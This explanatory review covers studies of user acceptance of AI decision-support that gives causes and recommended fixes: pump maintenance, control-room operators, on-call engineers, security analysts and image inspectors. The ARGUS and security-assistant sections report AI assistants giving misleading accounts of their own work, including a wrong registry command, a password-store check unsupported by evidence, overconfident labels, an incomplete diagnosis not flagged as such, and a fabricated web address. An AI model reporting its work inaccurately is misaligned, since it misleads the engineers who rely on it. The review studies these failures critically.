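# Whether users accept AI systems that explain causes and give guidance, and how much of the AI to show them

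## What users are asked to accept, and what can be shown or hidden

A decision-support system is a program that advises a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients at risk, factories use them to flag machines that are about to fail, and chat assistants now advise the public on a wide range of topics. Most newer systems use machine learning, so they derive their rules from past data instead of following rules that an expert wrote. Such a program can be accurate and still be a black box, meaning that its users cannot see or follow how it works.

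How much the advice helps depends on the end user, the person who receives a system's output and acts on it, as opposed to those who build, buy or regulate the system. End users often reject sound advice. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) describes earlier experiments in which computer-literate students kept ignoring a program's good advice, even though they could see that it did better than they did and real money depended on the result. Designers have tried to fix this by adding a cause and a recommended action to the advice, and by showing users more of the AI or less of it. The research on whether any of this works is hard to interpret, partly because people use the word "explanation" for different things.

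### One pump alarm

Take a pump with a vibration sensor and a model that turns the sensor's readings into a risk score. The score jumps and an alarm goes off. The operator's screen could show any of these lines:

- The vibration reading raised the risk score.
- A worn bearing is causing the vibration.
- Replace the bearing this week.

The line about the risk score is a model explanation, an account of what in the input led the model to its output. The line about the worn bearing is a root-cause explanation, an account of what in the world caused the problem the system found. The line about replacement is guidance, a recommendation of what to do next. Any one of them can be right while another is wrong. For example, the vibration may well have raised the score when the actual fault is a loose mounting bolt, in which case replacing the bearing would waste money.

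Model explanations often come from feature attribution, a family of methods that divide the credit for one prediction among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the method as comparing the prediction with a reference case and dividing the difference among the inputs. Suppose a typical pump scores 0.10 and a particular pump scores 0.70. An attribution might assign 0.45 of the 0.60 difference to vibration, 0.10 to temperature and 0.05 to the pump's age.

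People read attribution scores as a diagnosis. Sarpong and Commey collect published misreadings, including the claim that a highly ranked input matters more for the underlying phenomenon. An attribution reflects how the model responds to its inputs, so a claim about causes needs a separate causal model. If someone wraps the pump's sensor in foam, its reading and the score both drop, but the bearing keeps wearing out. Attribution methods also disagree with each other. In one comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite, covering six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

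A vibration reading alone does not identify what is wrong with a pump. *ECNN* (2025), a paper on monitoring industrial pumps, lists imbalance and misalignment among the faults that can change a vibration pattern. A person or another piece of software has to work out whether the cause is, for example, a bearing.

Engineering papers sometimes present a symptom as a cause. The software in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) looks for a small set of corrections that would bring the sensor readings back to what the model treats as normal. It then reports the three readings that need the largest corrections as "candidate root causes". A repair crew can use these as a hint about where to look, but for a vibrating pump the top candidate would simply be "vibration". The model in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) gets closer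 to a real cause. It contains equations for several ways a machine can fail, so when it predicts a breakdown it also outputs the most probable kind, and the maintenance team can address that mechanism.

Once the cause is known, choosing what to do about it is a further problem. *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026) treats detection, diagnosis (identifying the kind of failure) and guidance (identifying what should change) as separate jobs. For guidance, it computes the smallest change in the computer's measurements that would bring the estimated probability of failure below 0.3. This is again a calculation about the model, so it has the foam problem, and a change that lowers the score may not repair anything. Good guidance for the pump also depends on facts that no sensor records, such as whether a spare bearing is in stock.

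Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* that an attribution plot may not tell a machine-shop worker whether to replace a cutting tool, or why. Their system gives a large language model the predicted wear, the confidence in that prediction, recent trends and the most influential inputs, and the language model writes a report recommending whether to replace the tool. In blind ratings, experienced engineers preferred these reports to two fixed templates. But the better template closed most of the gap between the weaker one and the language model's reports, so most of the benefit seems to come from organizing the evidence around the decision, and a little from the fluent prose. The engineers rated the reports but did not act on them during machining jobs.

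### What a designer can show or hide

Root causes and guidance are about the pump. A separate set of choices concerns how much of the AI to put on the screen:

- That an AI is involved at all. Telling people so is disclosure. The same alarm can carry the label "monitoring system" or the label "AI prediction".
- How the model works. Model details are facts about the model itself, such as its type, its training data and its overall accuracy: "neural network, four years of data from 300 pumps, nine alarms in ten correct".
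- Why it gave this output, which is the model explanation.
- How sure it is about this particular alarm. A model that is right nine times in ten overall may be close to guessing on the case at hand.

A designer can hide everything on this list and still give the operator a cause and an instruction. Some designers document the model thoroughly but leave the operator not knowing what to do about the pump.

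Explanation on demand is a middle option between showing and hiding, in which the system gives a reason only when the user asks for it. Gregor and Benbasat's *Explanations from intelligent systems* reviewed the studies available by the end of the 1990s and concluded that people want explanations when something looks odd, when they want to learn, or when they lack specific knowledge the task requires. Users also appear to skip explanations that take too much effort to reach. The review recommended showing explanations automatically where they would not get in the way, and otherwise putting them behind a link.

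In *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*, Vorm gave graduate students descriptions of five imaginary systems, including a hiring tool, an investment program and a recommender of cancer treatments, and had them write down what they would want to know before following or ignoring the advice. Questions about the data, the system's logic and its confidence ranked highest, and uncertainty mattered more as the stakes rose. Roles also made a difference, although the students disagreed about how. They expected a professional who decides about other people to care about uncertainty, and a patient to care about the system's track record and whether the recommendation drew on the patient's own data.

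Vorm concludes that systems which explain themselves badly will not be widely used. The workshop doesn't support a claim that strong. The participants were students of human-computer interaction, and they didn't have to act on anything. They wrote questions because they were given sticky notes and asked to, which doesn't show whether an operator on a night shift would read the answers.

### Why an acceptance rate misleads

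Acceptance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or continuing to use the system. Trust is the belief that a system is reliable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The two don't always go together. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may put high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them, while someone else may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

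Behaviour is the better thing to measure, but a single acceptance rate hides most of what matters about it. Suppose a system gives each of two operators 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Acceptance rate | 84% | 84% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 30% |
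| Underreliance | 10% | 2.5% |

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, so its rate is the share of wrong advice that an operator accepts. Operator A accepts 12 of the 20 wrong pieces, and operator B accepts 6. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Operator A rejects 8 of the 80 correct pieces, and operator B rejects 2.

If every decision is a yes or no, an operator who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. Operator A is then right 80 times (72 correct acceptances plus 8 correct rejections) and operator B 92 times (78 plus 14). Accepting all the advice would also have given 80 right answers, so operator A's 16 refusals brought no overall improvement. A manager whose dashboard shows an 84% acceptance rate for both operators could not see this difference, and a redesign that raised the rate to 90% might have made decisions better or worse.

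If the operator already believed that the bearing was failing, their agreement with the alarm doesn't show that the alarm influenced them. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. Researchers can then count how often people who started wrong switched when the AI was right, and how often people who started right held firm when the AI was wrong. A helpful explanation should raise both counts.

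The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on input features, and explanations based on similar examples, among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. They also note frequent reports that explanations cause overreliance. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, many of them crowd workers, so the results may not fully carry over to a nurse or a plant operator who knows the job.

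### The Technology Acceptance Model

The Technology Acceptance Model addresses the other half of acceptance, which is continuing to use a system. It came out of the study of office software and is older than most of this research. According to the model, two beliefs shape a person's attitude to a program, which in turn shapes their intention to use it and then their actual use. These beliefs are perceived usefulness (that the program will improve one's performance at work) and perceived ease of use (that using it will take little effort).

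Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, developed questionnaire scales for usefulness and ease of use and tested them on 152 users of four programs. In the first study, usefulness correlated at 0.63 with the use that people reported, and ease of use at 0.45. In the second, the correlations with people's predictions of their own use were 0.85 and 0.59. Davis's regressions suggested that ease of use may work mostly by making a program seem more useful. Both studies compared people's answers with their other answers and did not record actual use. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* later tested the theory on an electronic mail system with a measure of actual use.

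The theory suggests that guidance would help users accept the pump's alarm, because it makes the alarm more useful, and that a page of model details would not, because it takes effort to read. Users who do not care how the model works should be happy not knowing. But the theory does not address whether the advice is right. Users could find a system useful and easy to use for quite a while even if its confident, convenient instructions were wrong.

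### From expert systems to deployed machine learning

The idea that explanations win acceptance goes back at least to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that reasoned with hand-written rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, assumed that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. There was little evidence on this until the 1990s. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that gave three types of explanation.

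A trace lists the steps that led to the conclusion. For the pump, it might show that vibration is above the limit and temperature is normal, so rule 12 applies and triggers the alarm. A justification gives the knowledge behind the conclusion, for instance that a worn bearing lets the shaft move, which produces this pattern of vibration. A strategy explanation describes the overall plan, such as checking for the most dangerous faults first. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes the most.

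That result favours explaining causes in the world over explaining how the program works, since a justification is close to a root-cause explanation and a trace is close to a model explanation. It comes from a laboratory study of twenty people and concerns what they believed about the conclusions. Ye and Johnson expected it to carry over to fields like auditing, where decisions are matters of judgement, the consequences are serious and nobody can readily check who was right. A pump crew, by contrast, can open the casing and look. Where checking is hard, a good justification may well persuade people to accept wrong advice about as readily as right advice.

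Gönül and colleagues give some grounds for that worry. They showed 116 business students 30 charts with forecasts and varied only whether the accompanying explanation was long or short, and confident or hesitant in tone. They measured acceptance by how little the students altered each forecast. When the forecast was a range, students accepted it most with long and confident explanations, although neither length nor a confident tone makes a forecast more accurate.

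*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) surveyed published accounts of machine learning deployments across many industries and found that end users are often wary of the systems. Explanation was one of several ways to address this, and often not the main one. The developers of Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, won over sceptical staff by involving them early and making accountability clear. They concluded that interpretability has limits as a way of building trust.

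Other systems have to show their reasons, which Paleyes and colleagues say happens when users understand machine learning or when regulators demand an explanation of decisions. In credit scoring, one team found that a machine-learning model beat the traditional scorecard but did not explain individual decisions, so they developed a technique for explaining them, which QuickBooks Capital then deployed. The survey also cites research inside companies in which most stakeholders, including executives, engineers and regulators, considered explainability essential. Few of these people are end users. They buy, build or regulate the system, so their requirements are weak evidence of what a loan officer wants on the screen.

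Some of the failures had nothing to do with explanation. Most doctors in a study of "Brilliant Doctor", a diagnostic tool in rural Chinese clinics, could not use it productively, largely because its design ignored the clinics' screen sizes and other software. In Atlanta, the developers of a system that picks buildings for fire inspection avoided resistance by presenting the results in the form that fire officers found clearest and most useful, roughly as Davis would have predicted. Reports like these come mostly from the teams that built the tools. If a team consulted its users, redesigned the screen and explained the model all at once, it cannot tell which of the three led users to accept the tool.

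## Control-room operators and on-call engineers given a cause and a recommended fix

An alarm usually signals a symptom, so the person on duty has to find the cause and choose a response, often while other alarms are going off. Several research teams have built software that gives both a cause and a recommended fix. The results so far suggest that users accept the cause fairly readily but are more suspicious of the fix, though the evidence is weaker than the teams imply.

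### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 people run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Most were students with limited knowledge of control rooms.

Each participant dealt with three faults. In one, the automatic pressure control on a tank fails and nitrogen stops flowing in, so the participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand before the pressure drops too far. In another, the nitrogen supply itself fails, and the participant has to switch to a slow backup and turn down a pump in the meantime. The hardest one starts when a temperature controller fails. It can't be repaired from the control room, so a field operator goes to fix it while the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating as alarms pile up.

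All participants had a list of alarms and a panel with a written procedure for each one. Roughly half also had a suggestion box in the corner of the screen. It gave the root cause of the failure the software predicted, even before the alarm went off, along with a shortened procedure and the exact value to enter on a controller. The operator clicked a button to acknowledge the suggestion and then carried out the steps by hand. The button blinked if the suggestion changed. As Abbas and colleagues describe it, the box did not explain how the software had worked out the cause or the instructions.

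### How the software finds a cause and picks an action

The main model behind the box is an influence diagram, a network that links quantities by probabilities and includes the operator's possible choices and how bad each outcome would be. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues built theirs from expert knowledge of the tank (*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, 2024). It covers the nitrogen flow, the pressure, possible faults, and consequences such as an explosion or an implosion. The software repeats the network over ten time steps to predict how the pressure will change.

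To find a fault, the software checks whether the current readings fit together. It computes a conflict score for readings e₁ to eₙ:

conf(e₁, …, eₙ) = log [ P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) ÷ P(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

The numerator is how likely the readings would be if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how likely they are to occur together. A score above zero means the readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated, so something unusual is happening.

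Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controller is in automatic mode half the time, the nitrogen flow is low a fifth of the time, and the two coincide only 1% of the time. If the operator's screen shows both at once, the score is log(0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01), or about 2.3, and the software flags a conflict. It then adds a candidate fault to the readings and recomputes the score. Say the controller is broken 2% of the time, and automatic mode, low flow and a broken controller occur together 0.9% of the time. The score becomes log(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 ÷ 0.009), or about −1.5. The fault explains the odd readings, so the software reports a broken controller as the cause. The readings have raised the probability of that fault from 2% to 90%.

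The software then works out the expected utility of each action a:

EU(a) = Σₕ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here h runs over the possible states of the plant, P(h | e) is the probability of each state given the readings, and U(a, h) is the value of taking action a in that state. The software recommends the action with the highest total. In the example, there is a 90% chance that the controller is broken and a 10% chance that it works. Setting the flow by hand has a utility of −1 if the controller is broken and −5 if it works, because hand control then adds risk with no benefit. Leaving the controller alone has a utility of −100 if it is broken and 0 if it works. The expected utility is −1.4 for hand control and −90 for leaving the controller alone, so the box would recommend that the operator take over.

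The recommendation needs everything the diagnosis needs, plus a correct list of actions and their correct costs. If the designers had badly misjudged the cost of manual control, the software could have found the right cause and still given bad advice.

The influence diagram only works in ranges, so a second model, a neural network that learned by trial and error on the simulated process, supplies the exact number for the controller. The network is a black box. As a safeguard, the operator sees its number only if it falls inside the range that the influence diagram recommends. Otherwise the operator sees the range.

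### Faster operators who may have understood less

| Measure | Participants with the suggestion box, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Closeness of actions to the operating manual | Higher |
| Alarms triggered and extra screens opened | Fewer |
| Workload they reported | Lower |
| How the plant ended up | About the same |
| Overall performance | Lower in the results, higher in the discussion |
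| Situational awareness | Lower in the results and discussion, higher in the abstract and conclusion |

As the table shows, Abbas and colleagues contradict themselves on two of the most important measures, overall performance and situational awareness. (Their group sizes, 23 and 25, also don't add up to 47.) They grade overall performance by recovery time, and the group with the box recovered faster, so the discussion is probably right about performance. Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in the plant and what will happen next. Mietkiewicz and colleagues, reporting on the same project, found better performance, lower workload and a possible loss of awareness as operators came to depend on the guidance, so a drop in awareness seems more likely.

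A drop in awareness would count against the idea that root causes help people understand, because the box gave operators the cause and one of the awareness questions was why a particular alarm had gone off. But the timing of the questions may have affected the results. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe the wider experiment in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. It had 92 participants and four versions of the control room. Observers questioned people while they worked. Most participants got their first question around the sixth minute, but people with the AI got theirs as early as the second minute, because the suggestions came early. Some of the gap in awareness could come from their having had less time to look around.

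Amazu and colleagues also found that many participants did not use the AI's suggestions. They followed the more familiar on-screen procedures instead, and some turned to the AI only when they realized they had no time to work through a full procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The AI's shortened procedure probably looked different from the full one even where the two agreed. Several participants were slow to notice the suggestion. Participants who could not tell whether their actions were having any effect often dropped the recommended steps and tried something else.

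Among people who had the box, those who found the AI easier to understand also scored higher on awareness, and those who stuck closely to its suggested values recovered faster. Understanding the AI may have helped them, or people who understood the plant may have found the suggestions easier to follow.

Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until the operator chooses to see them, though they did not test this. This design should reduce dependence on the AI, but operators in trouble would have to remember to ask, and several of these participants were slow to notice a box that was already on the screen.

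### An incident report, section by section

The best-documented example among professionals doing their own jobs comes from software operations. Kubernetes runs large applications as many small copies of programs, restarting and moving them as needed. When something breaks, an alert goes to an on-call engineer, who has to piece together what happened from several monitoring tools. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) presents an assistant that does this for the engineer and posts its report under the alert, in the chat channel where the engineers already work.

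ARGUS uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to look up logs, measurements and system settings through read-only connections. The model can recommend changes but cannot make them. Its instructions require it to cite a retrieved item for each factual claim and to write "Unknown" where it found nothing. The software sends back any report that lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert.

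In one test, Senja and colleagues set up an application to use a version of a program that did not exist. Kubernetes downloads each program as a package called an image, from an online store called a registry, and a tag on the image identifies the version. Because the tag was wrong, fewer copies of the program were running than the settings asked for, and this set off an alert. An ARGUS report has a fixed order, and for this incident it goes roughly like this:

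1. A title and a severity level.
2. What the alert means in plain language, which is that too few copies are running.
3. The root cause, which is that the image tag does not exist.
4. A causal explanation: Kubernetes cannot download the image, so the copies cannot start.
5. The key evidence, such as the application's settings and recent system events, with a label on each item showing where it came from.
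6. A table summarizing the findings.
7. Numbered recommended fixes.
8. A confidence label with a short note.
9. A list of the look-ups that succeeded and failed and the background material the model received. This stays folded until the engineer clicks on it.

The report combines a root-cause explanation, guidance and an explanation on demand. It includes little about the AI itself, and most of that concerns the search for evidence.

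A fixed rule sets the confidence label, based on the share of look-ups that succeeded and how many of three background sources contributed. The three sources are written troubleshooting guides, similar past incidents, and notes on particular subsystems. An earlier prototype had the language model rate its own confidence, but the ratings were unreliable and changed between runs on the same incident.

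| Look-ups that succeeded | No background source | One source | Two or three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% or more, but not all | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

For the missing tag, both look-ups succeeded and all three sources contributed, so the rule gives "Very High". The label measures how well the evidence gathering went, but an engineer could easily read it as the chance that the diagnosis is right or that the fix will work.

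### A correct diagnosis with the wrong command

Senja and colleagues injected ten faults into a test system and ran ARGUS once on each. Two raters scored the reports, and a practising on-call engineer settled their disagreements and corrected some scores they had agreed on.

| What the raters looked for | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report names the specific fault | 8 | 2 | 0 |
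| Evidence supports every claim about the cause | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| An engineer could carry out the fixes as written | 7 | 1 | 2 |

ARGUS diagnosed the faults well. Three of the ten set off the same alert for different reasons (the missing tag, a health check that always failed, and a command with a setting the program did not accept), and ARGUS distinguished them.

The report on the missing tag got full marks for its diagnosis but failed on its fix. The image came from Docker Hub, a public registry, but the recommended command queried Amazon's registry. Running the command would not have broken anything, because it only reads information, but it would have given no information about the right image. An engineer in a hurry might have taken the failed search as proof that someone had deleted the image. The company uses Amazon's registry for other images, so the command probably looked familiar.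 Both raters initially passed the fix as fully usable, and only the on-call engineer caught the mistake.

The other report that failed on its fixes recommended general connection checks without exact commands, including a check on a password store that appeared nowhere in the evidence. The partly usable fix came from a report on a crashing program. That report missed a reference to a configuration file, so it left out a check that its own commands depended on.

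The confidence label would not have helped anyone spot the flawed fixes. Going by the published look-up counts, the rule gives "Very High" to seven of the ten reports, including all three with flawed fixes. The other three get "High", and all of them had fully correct diagnoses and fully usable fixes. Ten reports are too few to show that flawed fixes tend to get higher labels, but the label clearly doesn't track how good the fix is.

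Senja and colleagues conclude that ARGUS is reliable about what went wrong and less reliable about what to do next. Their scores only weakly support this, because diagnoses got full marks eight times and fixes seven. Two of the three flawed fixes also came with diagnoses that were only partly right, so the missing tag was the only case where a fully correct diagnosis led to a bad fix. Each fault was run only once, and another attempt might have given the right command. The interviews are better evidence that people treat diagnoses and fixes differently.

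### Engineers who used the diagnosis and questioned the fix

Senja and colleagues showed the reports to six engineers with four to about eighteen years of experience, all from one company's on-call team. All six used the diagnosis to form their first idea of what was wrong, but they questioned the recommended fixes. "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it," one of them said. None wanted ARGUS to act entirely on its own. They described a gradual path in which it might first run commands from an approved list and later make changes that an engineer approves beforehand.

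Some engineers had already acted on a diagnosis. One said they skipped the usual first check and went straight to Amazon's console after a report named a missing image. Another could decide from the report alone, outside working hours, whether a problem needed attention that night. The engineers estimated that reports saved them 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar systems, but only two to five on routine problems. A newcomer learned enough from one report to take the next step on a system they had never worked with. Reports helped little when a senior engineer already recognized the alert.

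The diagnosis could also mislead. In one real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that Kubernetes could not download an image. An automatic clean-up policy on Amazon's side had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to that side, and its report did not indicate that the diagnosis was incomplete. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain of causes that an operator could have acted on. By that definition, the clean-up policy was the root cause. An engineer who accepted the diagnosis and restored the image might have lost it again at the next clean-up.

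Four of the six engineers found the reports too dense to read under pressure, and one habitually scrolled past the opening sections to the summary table. Two found the confidence label useful, while three ignored it or thought it could do harm, for instance by making the team settle on one explanation too early. The tool came from the engineers' own company, which may have made them judge it more kindly, although they still found plenty to criticize.

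A recommended fix deserves more caution than a diagnosis because a wrong command can take down a service that customers are using. An engineer can check a diagnosis against the log lines in the report, and a wrong one mostly wastes time until somebody acts on it. Most designers of AI systems for operations leave the action to people. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 operations systems that use language models and classed 14 as assistants that only advise and six as investigators that only read data. The other two could make changes within tight limits, but neither had controlled evidence that it improved outcomes in live operation.

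### What security analysts kept and what they deleted

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond interviews, with records of actual use from a university's security operations center, where analysts review alerts about possible intrusions and close each one with a written report. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built an AI assistant that investigates an alert, drafts the report, gives a verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) and recommends an action. Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 real alerts, and three of them accounted for 100 of these.

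Banstola and colleagues compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts kept all or part of the draft's text in 91% of cases, its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. On 34 alerts they deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one. They never added an action that the assistant had not proposed.

The 69% overstates how much analysts agreed with the assistant's advice, because it includes 38 alerts that the assistant considered benign. For those, it recommended doing nothing, and the analyst had nothing to delete. On the 70 alerts that it called uncertain or malicious, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times, or about half the time. The reports without the recommendation reused nearly as much of the draft text as the others, so analysts had not rejected the drafts as a whole.

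Analysts often knew something that the assistant did not. It marked 15 alerts of one type as uncertain because each looked suspicious on its own, but the analysts closed them all as benign. The alerts came from a tunnelling service that students commonly run on their own devices. The assistant had no tool for checking how common this was, just as an assistant may have no way to check whether a spare bearing is in stock. Nobody re-investigated the alerts independently, so it is unclear how many of the deletions were good decisions rather than underreliance.

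Evidence that analysts could check seems to have mattered more than written explanations. At first, the assistant gave its findings as accurate text, and analysts hardly used it. One insisted on repeating every look-up by hand. Banstola and colleagues then had the software attach screenshots of the web pages it had consulted. Because the language model could only produce text, analysts could be sure it had not made up the images. Analysts used the assistant on 1.4% of the center's alerts in its first four weeks and on 47.9% in the last four, and they kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the reports that had them. The increase in use can't be attributed to the screenshots alone, because over the same period the researchers changed the report layout and analysts learned to write their own instructions for the assistant.

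In an interview, one analyst said that to trust the assistant more, they "would need to see the pathway" to its conclusions, although the interface already displayed every step of the investigation. Across the 108 alerts, analysts asked for raw evidence six times and for an explanation once. They may have read the steps without needing to ask, or they may have cared more about the evidence than the reasoning. One of these requests exposed an error when an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and found that it appeared in none of the assistant's sources.

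By the end, another analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," referring to the assistant by name. The analysts strongly accepted the tool even though they routinely deleted its advice.

### Ericsson's engineers and the hidden settings

*From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption* (Shahedi, Khouzam and colleagues, 2025) describes a year spent with the telecommunications company Ericsson building TMLL, a tool that analyses traces, which are timestamped records of events in a running program. Ericsson's production systems generate 100,000 to 150,000 events per second, and few of its teams have a specialist who can interpret the traces.

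The tool hides its statistics from the engineer. It automatically chooses a method for detecting unusual readings, so there are no settings to tune, and it presents its findings in terms engineers use on the job. One part of the tool finds memory that a program never released and points to the responsible code. Another projects when a machine will run out of capacity and suggests how to add more. Results come with explanations, a confidence assessment and a recommended action.

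Shahedi and colleagues found that engineers had trouble turning results into action and trusting results they could not check. The researchers had expected to find that engineers wanted simpler, more automated tools. Engineers said they wanted a tool to "tell me what's wrong and what to do about it". One wanted the insights of an expert "but I don't want to become an expert myself". These users do not care how the model works, but they still wanted to know how the tool had reached its conclusion.

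The team also surveyed 40 people, mostly software developers, from Ericsson's wider networks and elsewhere:

- 77.5% put quality and trust in the results among the main factors in adopting such a tool, ahead of the learning curve (75%) and integration with existing tools (55%).
- 75% valued root-cause analysis, and 77.5% valued the detection of unusual behaviour.
- 67.5% preferred semi-automated analysis that leaves the user in control, and 20% preferred full automation.
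- 85% said that they were likely to try TMLL.

Respondents preferred semi-automation, but that question was about control, and a person can want the final say over a tool without wanting it to explain anything. Shahedi and colleagues nevertheless treat the preference as confirmation that explainable tools win more trust and adoption than black boxes. "Quality and trust in results" is similarly ambiguous because it combines whether results are correct with whether they seem so. All 40 respondents also gave high marks to root-cause analysis, interactive charts, automatic data cleaning and the detection of unusual behaviour, so the ratings are little help in predicting which of these would change anyone's behaviour. Company policy kept the researchers from collecting full usage figures.

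Ericsson has used a different tool for longer. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) describes software that sends incoming bug reports to the team most likely to fix them. It acts only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise leaves the report to a coordinator. Since April 2019 it has routed about 30% of bugs with 75% accuracy, and engineers resolve those bugs about 21% faster. Borg and colleagues found that adoption required monitoring the tool's accuracy and explaining why a bug went to a particular team. They also credit a gradual introduction and enthusiastic colleagues who promoted the tool, so again no single feature explains its acceptance.

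### Why the effect of the cause remains unknown

None of these projects shows whether adding a root cause makes people more likely to accept advice. In the formaldehyde plant, the suggestion box added a cause, a shorter procedure, an exact control value and an early warning at once, so any of them could have made the operators faster. The engineers gave opinions on finished ARGUS reports, which all contained both a cause and fixes, so there was no version without the cause to compare. The Ericsson survey recorded only preferences. The security assistant was in real use, but the analysts chose which alerts to give it, and the researchers kept changing it.

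A better experiment would show engineers the same incidents with one of four reports, chosen at random: the alert alone, the alert with a cause, the alert with a fix, or the alert with both. Some of the causes and fixes would be wrong. The researchers would record what the engineers did and count how often they followed good and bad advice with each version. If adding a cause made engineers follow good and bad fixes equally often, it would be persuading them without helping them tell good fixes from bad ones.

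It would be hard to separate the cause from the fix even in that experiment. The recommendation "replace the bearing" implies that the bearing is faulty. For an experienced engineer, the diagnosis "the image tag does not exist" is close to an instruction, because the obvious response is to correct the tag. This may partly explain why the ARGUS engineers were so willing to do without the recommended fixes. They could often work out what to do from the diagnosis, which a newcomer might not have been able to do.

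## Factory inspectors and radiologists shown where the AI saw a problem

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested one addition on its own, which the operations teams never did. Factory workers and radiologists inspected images with an AI's score for each one, and about half of each group also got a heatmap marking where the AI had found a problem. Everyone doing the same task saw the same images and scores, so only the heatmap or chance can explain a difference between those who got the heatmap and those who didn't. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

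### Two ways to make a heatmap

A heatmap is a see-through layer of colour over a picture. Yellow, orange and red mark the areas that matter most to the AI's output, and blue marks the rest. Senoner and colleagues used a different method to make the heatmaps for each task, and the colours don't mean quite the same thing in each.

The factory workers inspected photos of circuit boards. The software gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100 by comparing its photo with photos of faultless boards, using an index of how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and pattern. The heatmap makes a similar comparison place by place, so a bright patch marks a part of the board that looks different from the same part of a faultless one. Senoner and colleagues point out that the software needs only photos of faultless boards to learn from, so it can flag kinds of defect that nobody has seen before.

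The radiologists looked for lung lesions, abnormal spots that may be cancer. Here the AI was a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and the heatmap came from Grad-CAM, a common method for tracing a network's output back to parts of the image. It works like this:

1. Near its end, the network turns the X-ray into a stack of small grids. Each grid records how strongly one visual pattern appears in each part of the image.
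2. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates how much the lesion output would change if the pattern were slightly stronger. The average over the grid is its weight, w.
3. At each position, Grad-CAM multiplies the strength of each pattern, A, by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero: heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …).
4. It stretches the result over the X-ray and colours it.

In an invented example, a "round spot" pattern has a weight of 0.5 and a "rib edge" pattern has a weight of −0.2. Where the spot pattern has strength 4 and the rib pattern has strength 1, the heat is (0.5 × 4) + (−0.2 × 1) = 1.8, and the area glows. Where the strengths are 1 and 5, the total is (0.5 × 1) + (−0.2 × 5) = −0.5, which is set to zero, and the area stays blue. Real networks have hundreds of patterns, and most of them have no such simple names.

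A bright patch on a circuit board therefore means that the board looks odd there, while one on an X-ray means that the network's output depends on that area. Neither identifies the defect. The sample text for a circuit-board heatmap in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tells readers that the map shows where the model found an anomaly, "not why it occurred or which defect type it is". So a heatmap is a model explanation, not a root-cause explanation. That may have been enough at Siemens, because the workers only had to approve or reject each board.

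### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The factory experiment took place in 2021 in Zug, Switzerland. The final sample was 48 workers, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 photos, giving 9,600 assessments. Of the 200 boards, 28 had a missing, wrong or faulty component. Every photo came with a reference photo of a faultless board, as is normal at the factory. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often it was wrong.

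Senoner and colleagues mainly measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

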